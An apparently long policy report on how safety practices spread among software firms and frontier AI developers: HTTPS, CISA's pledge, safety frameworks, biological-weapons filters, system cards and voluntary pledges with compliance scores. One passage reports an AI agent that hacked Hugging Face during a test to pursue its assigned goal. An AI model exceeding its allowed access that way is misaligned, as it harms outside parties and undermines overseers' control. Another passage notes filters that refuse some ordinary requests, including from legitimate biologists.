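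Two later changes brought encryption to those sites. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit backed by Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others, opened to the public in December 2015. It issued free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. Hosting companies could then switch on encryption for all their customers at once, as WordPress.com did in April 2016, so many site owners never had to make a decision.

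The other change came from browsers. Google had slightly favoured encrypted sites in its search rankings since 2014. In January 2017 its Chrome browser, the world's most popular, began to show a "Not secure" label beside the address of unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. In July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page.

HTTPS adoption rose quickly. According to Mozilla's Firefox data, the share of page loads that used HTTPS rose from 46 percent at the start of 2017 to 67 percent at the end, and reached 77 percent a year later. In Chrome, according to Google, the share rose from between 30 and 45 percent in 2015 to between 95 and 99 percent around 2020, depending on the operating system, and has barely changed since. Firefox's worldwide figure is lower, at around 80 percent.

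To reach the remaining unencrypted sites, Google announced in October 2025 that Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to an unencrypted public site, and planned to make this the default a year later.

HTTPS protects the connection to a site but does not guarantee that the site is legitimate, since fraudsters can get free certificates too. Google removed the padlock symbol from Chrome's address bar in 2023 because many people took it to mean that a site was trustworthy.

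### A government pledge without enforcement

CISA started its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023 to shift the work of security from customers to software makers. In May 2024 it launched the campaign's pledge with 68 companies. Signers promise a good-faith effort towards seven goals, such as fewer default passwords and wider use of multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password. They should publicly show measurable progress within a year of signing.

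The number of signers grew fast. It reached 248 after six months, according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, and around 300 by April 2025, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a post on the blog of the security company Bright Defense, gives the number as 367 in July 2026.

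Evidence of progress grew more slowly. Cable, who helped run the pledge, told The Record at the six-month mark that about 15 companies had published concrete reports. That was 6 percent of the signers at the time, though no company had yet reached its one-year deadline. An undated copy of CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists only ten companies. The list is incomplete, since it omits Okta and Sophos, which have described their progress elsewhere, but it gives customers no information about most of the other signers.

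Signing requires little of a company, since CISA neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that signers keep it. Cable said the agency would not remove signers that failed to report, because it wanted the public to see who had not followed through. He also planned to have an independent organisation judge their progress. Cybersecurity Dive reported that industry executives had objected to firmer commitments in the original draft.

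Some signers made real changes. Fortinet began requiring customers to receive automatic security updates, and Microsoft agreed to publish records of all flaws in its cloud products, which goes beyond the pledge. Cable believes the pledge sped up such work, but it is hard to tell how much because the companies had other reasons to act. Snowflake, for instance, decided to block password-only sign-ins after thieves used stolen passwords to take data from many of its customers in 2024.

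By April 2025 Cable and the two other senior advisers behind the campaign had left CISA. A month earlier, the software trade group BSA had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", without naming the pledge. CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the principles but its approach would evolve. The list of signers has kept growing, perhaps because signing requires so little.

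Britain legislated on one of the pledge's seven goals. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* contrasts the pledge with Britain's law on smart devices, which bans default passwords outright.

### Which causes mattered most

| Practice | Early adopter | How far it spread | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix deadlines | Google Project Zero, 2014 | Vendors met the deadline for 95.5% of its reports by July 2025 | An outsider's deadline |
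| Bug bounties | Netscape, 1995 | Common among large technology companies, rare among large companies in general in 2017 | Low cost, firms that run them for others |
| Data-request reports | Google, 2010 | All five of the largest US technology companies by 2015 | Embarrassment, low cost |
| HTTPS | Netscape, mid-1990s | 95 to 99% of Chrome page loads from about 2020 | Free certificates, browser warnings |
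| Secure by Design pledge | 68 companies, 2024 | 367 signers by July 2026, few with a progress report on CISA's page | Low cost, government invitation |

Low cost helped all five practices spread, but it can't explain the timing. Although data-request reports were about as cheap to produce in 2011 as in 2013, customers had become suspicious by 2013. Embarrassment of this kind works quickly on well-known companies but is less useful for keeping a practice going, as the gap in X's reports suggests.

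An outsider's disclosure deadline keeps pressure on vendors for longer because the outsider applies it to every new flaw, even if the vendor met earlier deadlines. But this works only if someone is skilled enough to find flaws and independent enough to publish them, and it covers only the flaws that person finds.

The causes are hardest to separate in the case of HTTPS, because free certificates and browser warnings arrived close together. In the threshold model, where a firm adopts a practice once enough others have, a free tool lowers every firm's cost and a gatekeeper penalizes firms that don't adopt. Firefox's measure of HTTPS use rose by 21 percentage points in 2017, before Chrome put its warning on every unencrypted page, so that warning can't have caused the rise directly. Free certificates probably caused much of it. But Chrome was already marking some unencrypted pages that year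 and had said that it would eventually mark them all, so site owners could anticipate the penalty.

None of the five practices became nearly universal across an industry without a gatekeeper or a law. The nearest exception is the Project Zero deadline, which vendors met almost every time although no law required it and no gatekeeper could shut them out. But they faced a penalty they had not agreed to and could not escape, so their compliance was hardly voluntary in the ordinary sense.

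The evidence is more encouraging for small groups of prominent companies. The five largest American technology companies all came to publish data-request reports without a law or gatekeeper requiring it, though this took five years and a scandal. Frontier AI developers are also few and well known, so these companies may be a better guide to their behaviour than the millions of websites that needed a browser warning before they changed.

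### Where the comparison with AI is weak

These practices seldom required a company to delay its main product. Microsoft could keep selling Windows while it fixed a flaw, and a shop could stay open while it installed a certificate. An AI developer that pauses training or holds back a finished model does delay its main product, so the five cases are better evidence of whether developers will copy one another's reports and tests than of whether they will copy a delay.

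Adoption of most of these practices was also easier to observe. A browser can check for encryption on every visit, and anyone can check whether a 90-day disclosure deadline has passed. Some results are hard to observe even in software security. Cable said that CISA could measure how well companies recorded their flaws, but had no single source of data on whether they still shipped products with default passwords. The safety of an AI model is harder still to judge, because a model may have a dangerous ability that testing failed to bring out.

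A single holdout among AI developers can also do far more harm than a website without HTTPS. Such a website mainly endangers its own visitors, so HTTPS brings most of its benefit once it covers 95 percent of traffic.

These five practices are well known partly because they spread, and a fair test would include some that did not. One is Do Not Track, a setting that the main browsers added from 2011 so that users could ask websites not to track them. It took very little work to build, but honouring it would have reduced the advertising income that many sites relied on. The browsers did not penalise sites that ignored the request. Most sites ignored it, and the group writing the standard closed in January 2019.

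## How safety frameworks and safeguards spread between AI developers

Twelve AI developers, including Anthropic, have published safety frameworks, and seven of them published their first within the same fifteen days. The dates come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collects every public version Zhu could retrieve.

| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | |
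| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 8 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 9 |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | 9½ |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 16½ |
| G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Nvidia | 6 to 17 February 2025 | 16½ to 17 |

Naver is a South Korean internet company, Magic an American start-up that builds coding models, and G42 a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Adler rounded Meta's delay up to 17 months. All seven of the February companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which set the Paris AI summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 as the deadline for a framework.

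After that, the number of companies with frameworks stopped rising. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the same twelve companies, and Zhu's September 2026 collection adds no others. Mistral in France and Zhipu in China are among the companies that signed at Seoul but had no framework in METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The count of twelve is also generous, because some of the companies that adopted frameworks had no frontier model. Magic promised to run a full set of dangerous-capability tests only once its models scored above 50 percent on a public coding benchmark. G42 presumes that a model is below its thresholds if it scores lower than an outside model already judged to be below them. Frameworks are less common among companies that sell AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent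 Index* (2026) found references to a safety framework for 15 of 30 agents, even counting broader documents such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, and no safety framework documentation for 10.

### What companies copied and what they changed

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run the model. Capability thresholds, conditions for holding back a release and the timing of tests each appear in nine. Eight have conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, so that it doesn't underestimate them.

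These counts record only whether an element is present, and METR's quotations from the frameworks show that an element can be present but weak. METR counts Nvidia as having conditions for halting development because its framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though it doesn't define when a pause would be necessary. OpenAI promises not to release a highly capable model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but its leadership makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Under accountability, METR includes both Anthropic's yearly outside review and Cohere's practice of having its chief scientist decide whether a product is safe.

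Three leading companies each have a biological-weapons threshold, so comparing them is a good way to see what changed as companies copied each other's frameworks. The table uses the versions METR quoted in December 2025.

| | Anthropic (version 2.2) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model would help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
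| To do what | Make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause additional harm "at severe scale" with any of the four kinds of weapon |
| Compared with | No baseline in the threshold itself | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Security required | Protection against most attackers, including criminals and terrorists | Six kinds of security practice | The second of RAND's security levels, or whatever else the company judges adequate |
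| Effect on development | No training of equally capable models until the security is ready | None until a higher threshold, "Critical" | Continues if the company judges the risk acceptable |
| Outside review | A yearly check that the company followed its procedures | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | Possible disclosure to outside organisations |

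The three companies' entries in the top two rows are similar. All three worry about a model that would let people without much expertise or money do what now takes a specialist. The differences grow further down the table, where the promises are harder to keep. Only Anthropic said it would stop training at this threshold, and only Anthropic committed to a regular outside review.

The baseline in the third row determines whether a careless rival can affect a company's threshold. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline is fixed. Under its framework, Amazon compares its model with other publicly available research and tools. If those include rivals' models, then a rival's release of a dangerous model makes Amazon's model less likely to count as providing extra help, and Amazon may never have to apply its safeguards.

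Frameworks differ in similar ways outside biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they vary in how often companies test, how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, and whether the last resort is to pause development or to delete a model's weights. Companies also haven't adopted many of one another's best practices. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calculates that a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. Several of the frameworks have changed since then, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

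### Whether Anthropic caused the others to follow

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed its example "within a few months". OpenAI published its framework about three months after Anthropic's, which fits that description, but Google DeepMind took about eight, which is long for "a few". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, also says that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, though it does not list which.

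The texts of some frameworks support this. Naver's framework set a goal of testing every three months, or sooner if performance grew sixfold. The first RSP had a similar rule, with a three-month interval and a fourfold threshold, so Naver probably did not arrive at its formula independently.

Shared wording doesn't always show who copied whom. Magic's framework of July 2024 has a threshold for models that cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". Nearly the same phrase appears in version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, from May 2025. Anthropic may have borrowed from Magic, or both may have taken the idea from a third party.

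METR, which originated the idea of such policies, may be that third party, and it has kept promoting them. On its *Published company policies* page, METR provides example drafts and invites developers to ask for advice. This makes a framework easier to produce. The first RSP took a good deal of Amodei's time, whereas a later adopter could start with a finished document and an adviser who knew the others.

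OpenAI may also have been writing a framework already. On 26 October 2023, 37 days after the RSP came out, it announced a new team for catastrophic risks and said that the team would develop a "risk-informed development policy". Some of the work had probably begun before the RSP came out, although a company could respond to a rival that quickly. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., May 2023) had already proposed the underlying idea, that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and base decisions about training and release on the results. The paper came from Google DeepMind, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and the organisation that METR was then part of.

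The field was small. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, as had Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board. Ideas could easily have passed between these people in conversation, in any direction. Nobody has published evidence that they did, so shared staff and personal ties remain a plausible but largely untested explanation.

Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, expecting this to help companies share good practices. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all responded. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had full frameworks within seven months of the summit, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs fifteen months after it. All five received the same request, so it can't explain the difference in timing. Concerned staff and earlier research on dangerous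 capabilities probably explain more of it.

The Seoul deadline explains the timing of the last seven companies' policies much better than imitation does. The companies had been able to read Anthropic's policy for more than sixteen months, yet all seven published within about a week of the Paris summit. Anthropic's policy still played a part, because governments would have found it harder to ask for a document that no company had yet written. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that three of the sixteen original signatories already had detailed policies when they signed the Seoul commitments. By signing, the rest agreed to produce much the same thing.

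Anthropic probably deserves more credit for the form of other developers' frameworks than for their decision to publish one. OpenAI would probably have published something similar without Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), though perhaps later and in a different form. Meta could read the RSP but still waited for a deadline before publishing its own framework. New adopters' motives will be even harder to judge, because California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026, a requirement that Anthropic supported.

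Anthropic has also promised, in version 3.0 of its RSP, to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective than its own and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise. But Anthropic can keep it only when it knows enough about a competitor's safeguards to judge them.

### Filters against help with biological weapons

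Filters spread between leading developers faster than frameworks did. Anthropic switched on its classifiers when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it treated the model as having reached the "High" biological threshold and added automated monitors that could block dangerous biological content. The framework that xAI published in August also included filters for biological-weapons topics. As quoted by METR, it required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in an internal test before release.

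Three companies therefore had such filters within about three months. Anthropic says that some companies built theirs "in a similar vein" to its own. The techniques are similar, but that doesn't establish that the other companies copied Anthropic. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had already written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and its April 2025 framework required safeguards for any model that reached that point. OpenAI would have needed something like these filters in July regardless of what Anthropic did in May. The gap was probably short mainly because the two companies' models reached similar abilities at about the same time.

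By going first, Anthropic could show that the filters were affordable. The company describes their cost as reasonable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) gives more precise figures for a research version tested at Anthropic. The filters added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model, and the model refused an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary users' requests. For a company with millions of users, the extra computing is a noticeable expense and the refusals regularly annoy customers, including some biologists with legitimate questions, but withholding the model would cost far more.

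A developer of open-weight models can't copy this practice in the same form. The filters run on the developer's computers, between the user and the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

### System cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a particular model that gives its safety test results and describes its safeguards. It grew out of the model card, a shorter document that Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Anthropic did not start the practice, since OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, six months before Anthropic's first RSP.

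METR reports that by 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published results of tests for cyberattack abilities in model cards or similar reports. It is hard to tell how fast the practice spread, because model cards range from a page of benchmark scores to a long account of what testers found. Zhu cites a study in which Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards and found that developers filled them in very unevenly. Most of those cards were for models far from the frontier.

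Testing a model for its model card is expensive and takes time before a launch, so a company in a hurry has a reason to release the model first and the card afterwards. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card, and xAI released Grok 4 that July, about six weeks before its card. A late card still informs researchers, but people outside the company can't use it to raise objections before the public has the model.

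California's law now requires a large frontier developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved, before or when it deploys a new frontier model.

Anthropic has meanwhile moved to a more demanding kind of report, the Risk Report, due every three to six months. Each covers all of the company's public models and some internal ones, and explains why it decided to proceed. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier developer did this in a structured way.

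### Documents that describe intended behaviour

Documents that set out how a model should behave have spread more slowly among the leading developers. In May 2023, Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models, a list of principles it used to train them. OpenAI published its equivalent, the Model Spec, a year later. The best-known examples still come from these two companies.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The Singaporean news outlet CNA reports that the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should now work out what users, developers and OpenAI intend, not just follow instructions literally. CNA notes the resemblance to Anthropic's approach, and also that the revision followed criticism of OpenAI over an AI agent that, during a test, hacked Hugging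 Face, a site where developers share models. An agent that breaks rules to pursue its assigned goal is a good reason to rethink how models interpret instructions, even without Anthropic's example.

Writing such a document takes much less work than training a model to follow it. OpenAI said that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods to close the gap. Publishing the document also exposes a company to scrutiny, since anyone who uses the model can compare what it does with what the company said it should do.

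## Joint pledges and whether their signatories kept them

A company that copies a rival's safety practice chooses its own version and timing, whereas companies that sign a joint pledge accept a common text and sometimes a deadline. The public list of signatories also shows which companies have not signed. A pledge can also help when adoption has stalled because each company is waiting for another, as in the threshold example.

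Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had gone over a framework for vetting frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but had no plans to publish it. Without the text, nobody outside that group can check whether participating companies are doing what they agreed to do.

### The White House commitments of 2023

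In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies agreed to start immediately and continue until regulations covered the same issues. The White House did not set up any way to monitor whether the companies kept the commitments.

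Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked companies' compliance themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. One indicator was whether a company empowered its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse. A company earned that point if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group settled any disagreements.

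| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The sixteen companies averaged 53 percent. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, ranked in the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten averaged 41 percent.

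Early signatories also scored higher, but this is almost the same finding, because the first seven signatories were the Forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored lower than the average company that signed two months later, so signing early probably didn't cause the higher scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Forum membership also raised scores slightly in a direct way, because one of the 30 points went mostly to members.

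The scores also varied a great deal from one commitment to another.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Eight companies made no such models and got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, 5 reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering safety teams |
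| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

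The last row has two figures because Palantir gets full marks for weight security in the paper's detailed tables but zero in the text. The companies did worst on this commitment by either figure.

The companies were better at keeping promises that also helped to sell their models. Every company described what its models could do, which also served as advertising, but fewer than a third published safety evaluations. Many companies said they red-teamed their models, but only two had tested for the full range of risks that every signatory had promised to cover.

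### What the scores leave open

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights. But companies don't need to stay completely silent about weight security, since at least one company published enough to earn each of the points for it.

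The July 2023 pledge was also narrow, covering only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others already released. A company that never built such a model had promised very little, though Wang and colleagues still graded its leading model.

High scores can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps and deducted none for conduct that contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

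The two scorers initially agreed on about three-quarters of the scores. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single judgement separates OpenAI from Anthropic, and their order means little. The 34-point gap between the Forum's members and the other companies is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

The study's most serious limit as evidence about a race to the top is that it has no baseline. It can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge, and much of what earned them points may already have been normal practice. Wang and colleagues propose that signatories of future pledges publish a report after, say, six months, explaining what they did for each commitment and whether the pledge changed anything.

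Someone would still have to check those reports. Meta, for example, said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that a company shared beyond what it made public.

### The Seoul commitments

The central promise of the Seoul commitments is easier to check. Each signatory agreed in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit the following February, so an observer could begin by looking for that document.

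The text contains eight commitments, grouped under risk management, accountability and transparency. A company must assess the risks of its models before and during training and before release. It must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what it will do if a model reaches them. If it can't keep the risks below those thresholds, it must not develop or deploy the model. It must assign responsibility inside the company and explain how outsiders, such as governments, take part in its assessments. Companies choose their own thresholds, and they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

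Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, a much wider group than the White House had assembled. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, had also joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

| | First sixteen signatories | Later signatories |
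|---|---|---|
| Published before 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
| Published in February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Nvidia |
| No framework in METR's or Zhu's collections | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework, most of them on time. The last of the February frameworks came out on the 17th, six days after the summit ended. xAI published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a revised version within three months but took six months to release it.

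Nineteen months after the deadline, Zhu's collection still had no framework from the other eight. The gap matters less for Inflection, which had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed, and for IBM and Samsung, which mostly build smaller models. It is more serious for Mistral and Zhipu, which release capable open-weight models.

Publishing a framework did not always fulfil the pledge. Every signatory had promised not to deploy a model whose risks it could not control, but METR found conditions for withholding a model in only nine of the twelve frameworks. At least three companies therefore met or nearly met the deadline with a document that lacked something they had promised to include.

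Even so, the cluster of frameworks around the Paris summit suggests that the deadline had a large effect for a pledge without penalties.

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers had already agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Companies may have been quicker to publish frameworks partly because the public can see whether they have done so, but can't easily see whether a government institute has access to an unreleased model.

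Someone also had to keep the Seoul list up to date. The British government added signatories to it three days before the Paris summit began, too early to record which companies had met the deadline. METR, which has no authority over the companies, kept the public count of frameworks.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Its title refers to "super intelligence", which, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out four layers of checks that each company should have:

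- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether it breaks into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
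- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The accord has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a light approach and contrasts it with the voluntary government scrutiny of new models that Trump ordered in June.

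The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, so their absence from the accord doesn't mean they have no safety practices.

Critics say the accord's signatories had already promised more, and they are right about the most demanding promises. All six had signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, but the accord's four layers set no thresholds and never require a company to hold back a model. They also leave out public reporting, which every signatory except xAI had promised in 2023, so an auditor could find serious faults and report them only to the company's board.

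The criticism is weaker on outside assessment, where the accord adds something that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own frameworks lacked. In the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, neither company promised a standing auditor to check whether its controls worked.

How much the accord adds depends on the audits. According to National Law Review, it does not name the auditors or set detailed standards for what they must test. A company could hire a lenient firm, give it an easy task and still say it had kept its pledge.

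Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The best argument for this provision is that customers and governments can't compare audit results if six auditors each apply a different test. A common test would also make a weak audit easier to recognise. Regular meetings could reassure companies that would accept a burdensome practice if they expected their rivals to do the same, which is the problem in an assurance game.

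However, companies that write their own standards have a reason to choose ones they already meet, and competition law limits what rivals may agree to in private. The meetings are more useful than another general promise only if they lead to a published standard that requires at least one signatory to change its practice.

### Dates for the accord

The accord gained deadlines nine weeks after it was signed. On 3 December, officials from Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended on its behalf. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates from the White House statement.

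| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies agreed to the December date but will only "aim" for the board meeting. Auditors should therefore be in place a month before the minimum standards are due. The first board reviews may happen before any auditor has tested the controls against those standards, and early compliance will mostly be hiring people and holding meetings.

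These are still more useful than the original text, because outsiders can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) credits the auditor deadline to the White House task force. If that is right, a government set the date, as at Seoul.

A further pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, followed at once. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of these ten principles for "responsible development" of AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British-American relations, drafted them after King Charles III invited the companies to a meeting in Scotland. The principles are too new to have a record of compliance. Microsoft stayed out of one pledge and joined this one within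 about two months, so a company's absence from a single pledge is weak evidence about its conduct.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Pledges leave companies to work out the details, and they do much of that work at the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, the same month as the first White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes it as an industry-supported nonprofit that works on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks. Members must show that they have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.

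The Frontier Model Forum helps companies with two of their pledges. Since April 2025 it has published technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, which may make it easier for companies to turn the Seoul text into procedures. In March 2025 it announced an agreement among its members to share information, and in February 2026 it gave an update on their sharing of information about threats and vulnerabilities. If one company discovers a way around its safeguards, sharing the discovery can help the others before attackers try the same method on them.

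That agreement came three months after the cut-off date for Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. They had already given Forum members a point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, so the score may have reflected membership more than any sharing.

According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, the signatories of the 2026 accord agreed on 3 December to coordinate their work through the Forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. Nvidia and xAI were not members of the Forum at the end of 2024, so this could bring its methods to companies outside its earlier membership. But the Forum depends on its members' support, so it is better suited to writing a shared method than to exposing a member that ignores that method.

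Three of its founders have also planned a separate organisation to set AI safety standards without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which cited people familiar with the matter. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A smaller group might agree on a demanding standard more quickly, but Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the rest would then have to decide whether to accept rules that their competitors had written.

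## How outside reviewers grade the adopted practices

A company can keep its promise to publish a safety framework by publishing one that commits it to very little. Three groups outside the industry have tried to measure how substantial developers' practices are. The nonprofit SaferAI scored the text of the twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their overall approach to safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much thirteen companies disclose about their main models.

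| | SaferAI's evaluation | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 65, weighted | 37, no fixed weights | 100, one point each |
| Who scores | Four SaferAI researchers | Seven outside experts | A team of academics |
| Highest | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 (C+) | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, 0.33 (F) | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| Middle | Median 18% | Mean 1.27 | Mean 41 |

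### What the frameworks promise

SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are acceptable, what it does about them, and who is responsible. One researcher scored each framework from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard) on the first three groups, and another scored the fourth. Two colleagues then checked the results for consistency. A framework scores higher for saying a company "will" do something than for saying it "may".

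SaferAI describes its benchmark as aspirational, so the differences between companies are more informative than the top score of 34 percent. A company that adopted the best provisions from all the frameworks would score 75 percent on governance, but the median company scored 20 percent. On risk analysis, such a company would score 39 percent, compared with a median of 17 percent. The two gaps may have different causes. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and AI developers could copy these roles but mostly haven't, while for risk analysis there may not yet be a good method to copy.

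In governance, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and all twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. They scored this low even though a race to the top should work best for governance practices, because the practices are proven, rivals can read about them, and they cost much less than delaying a model.

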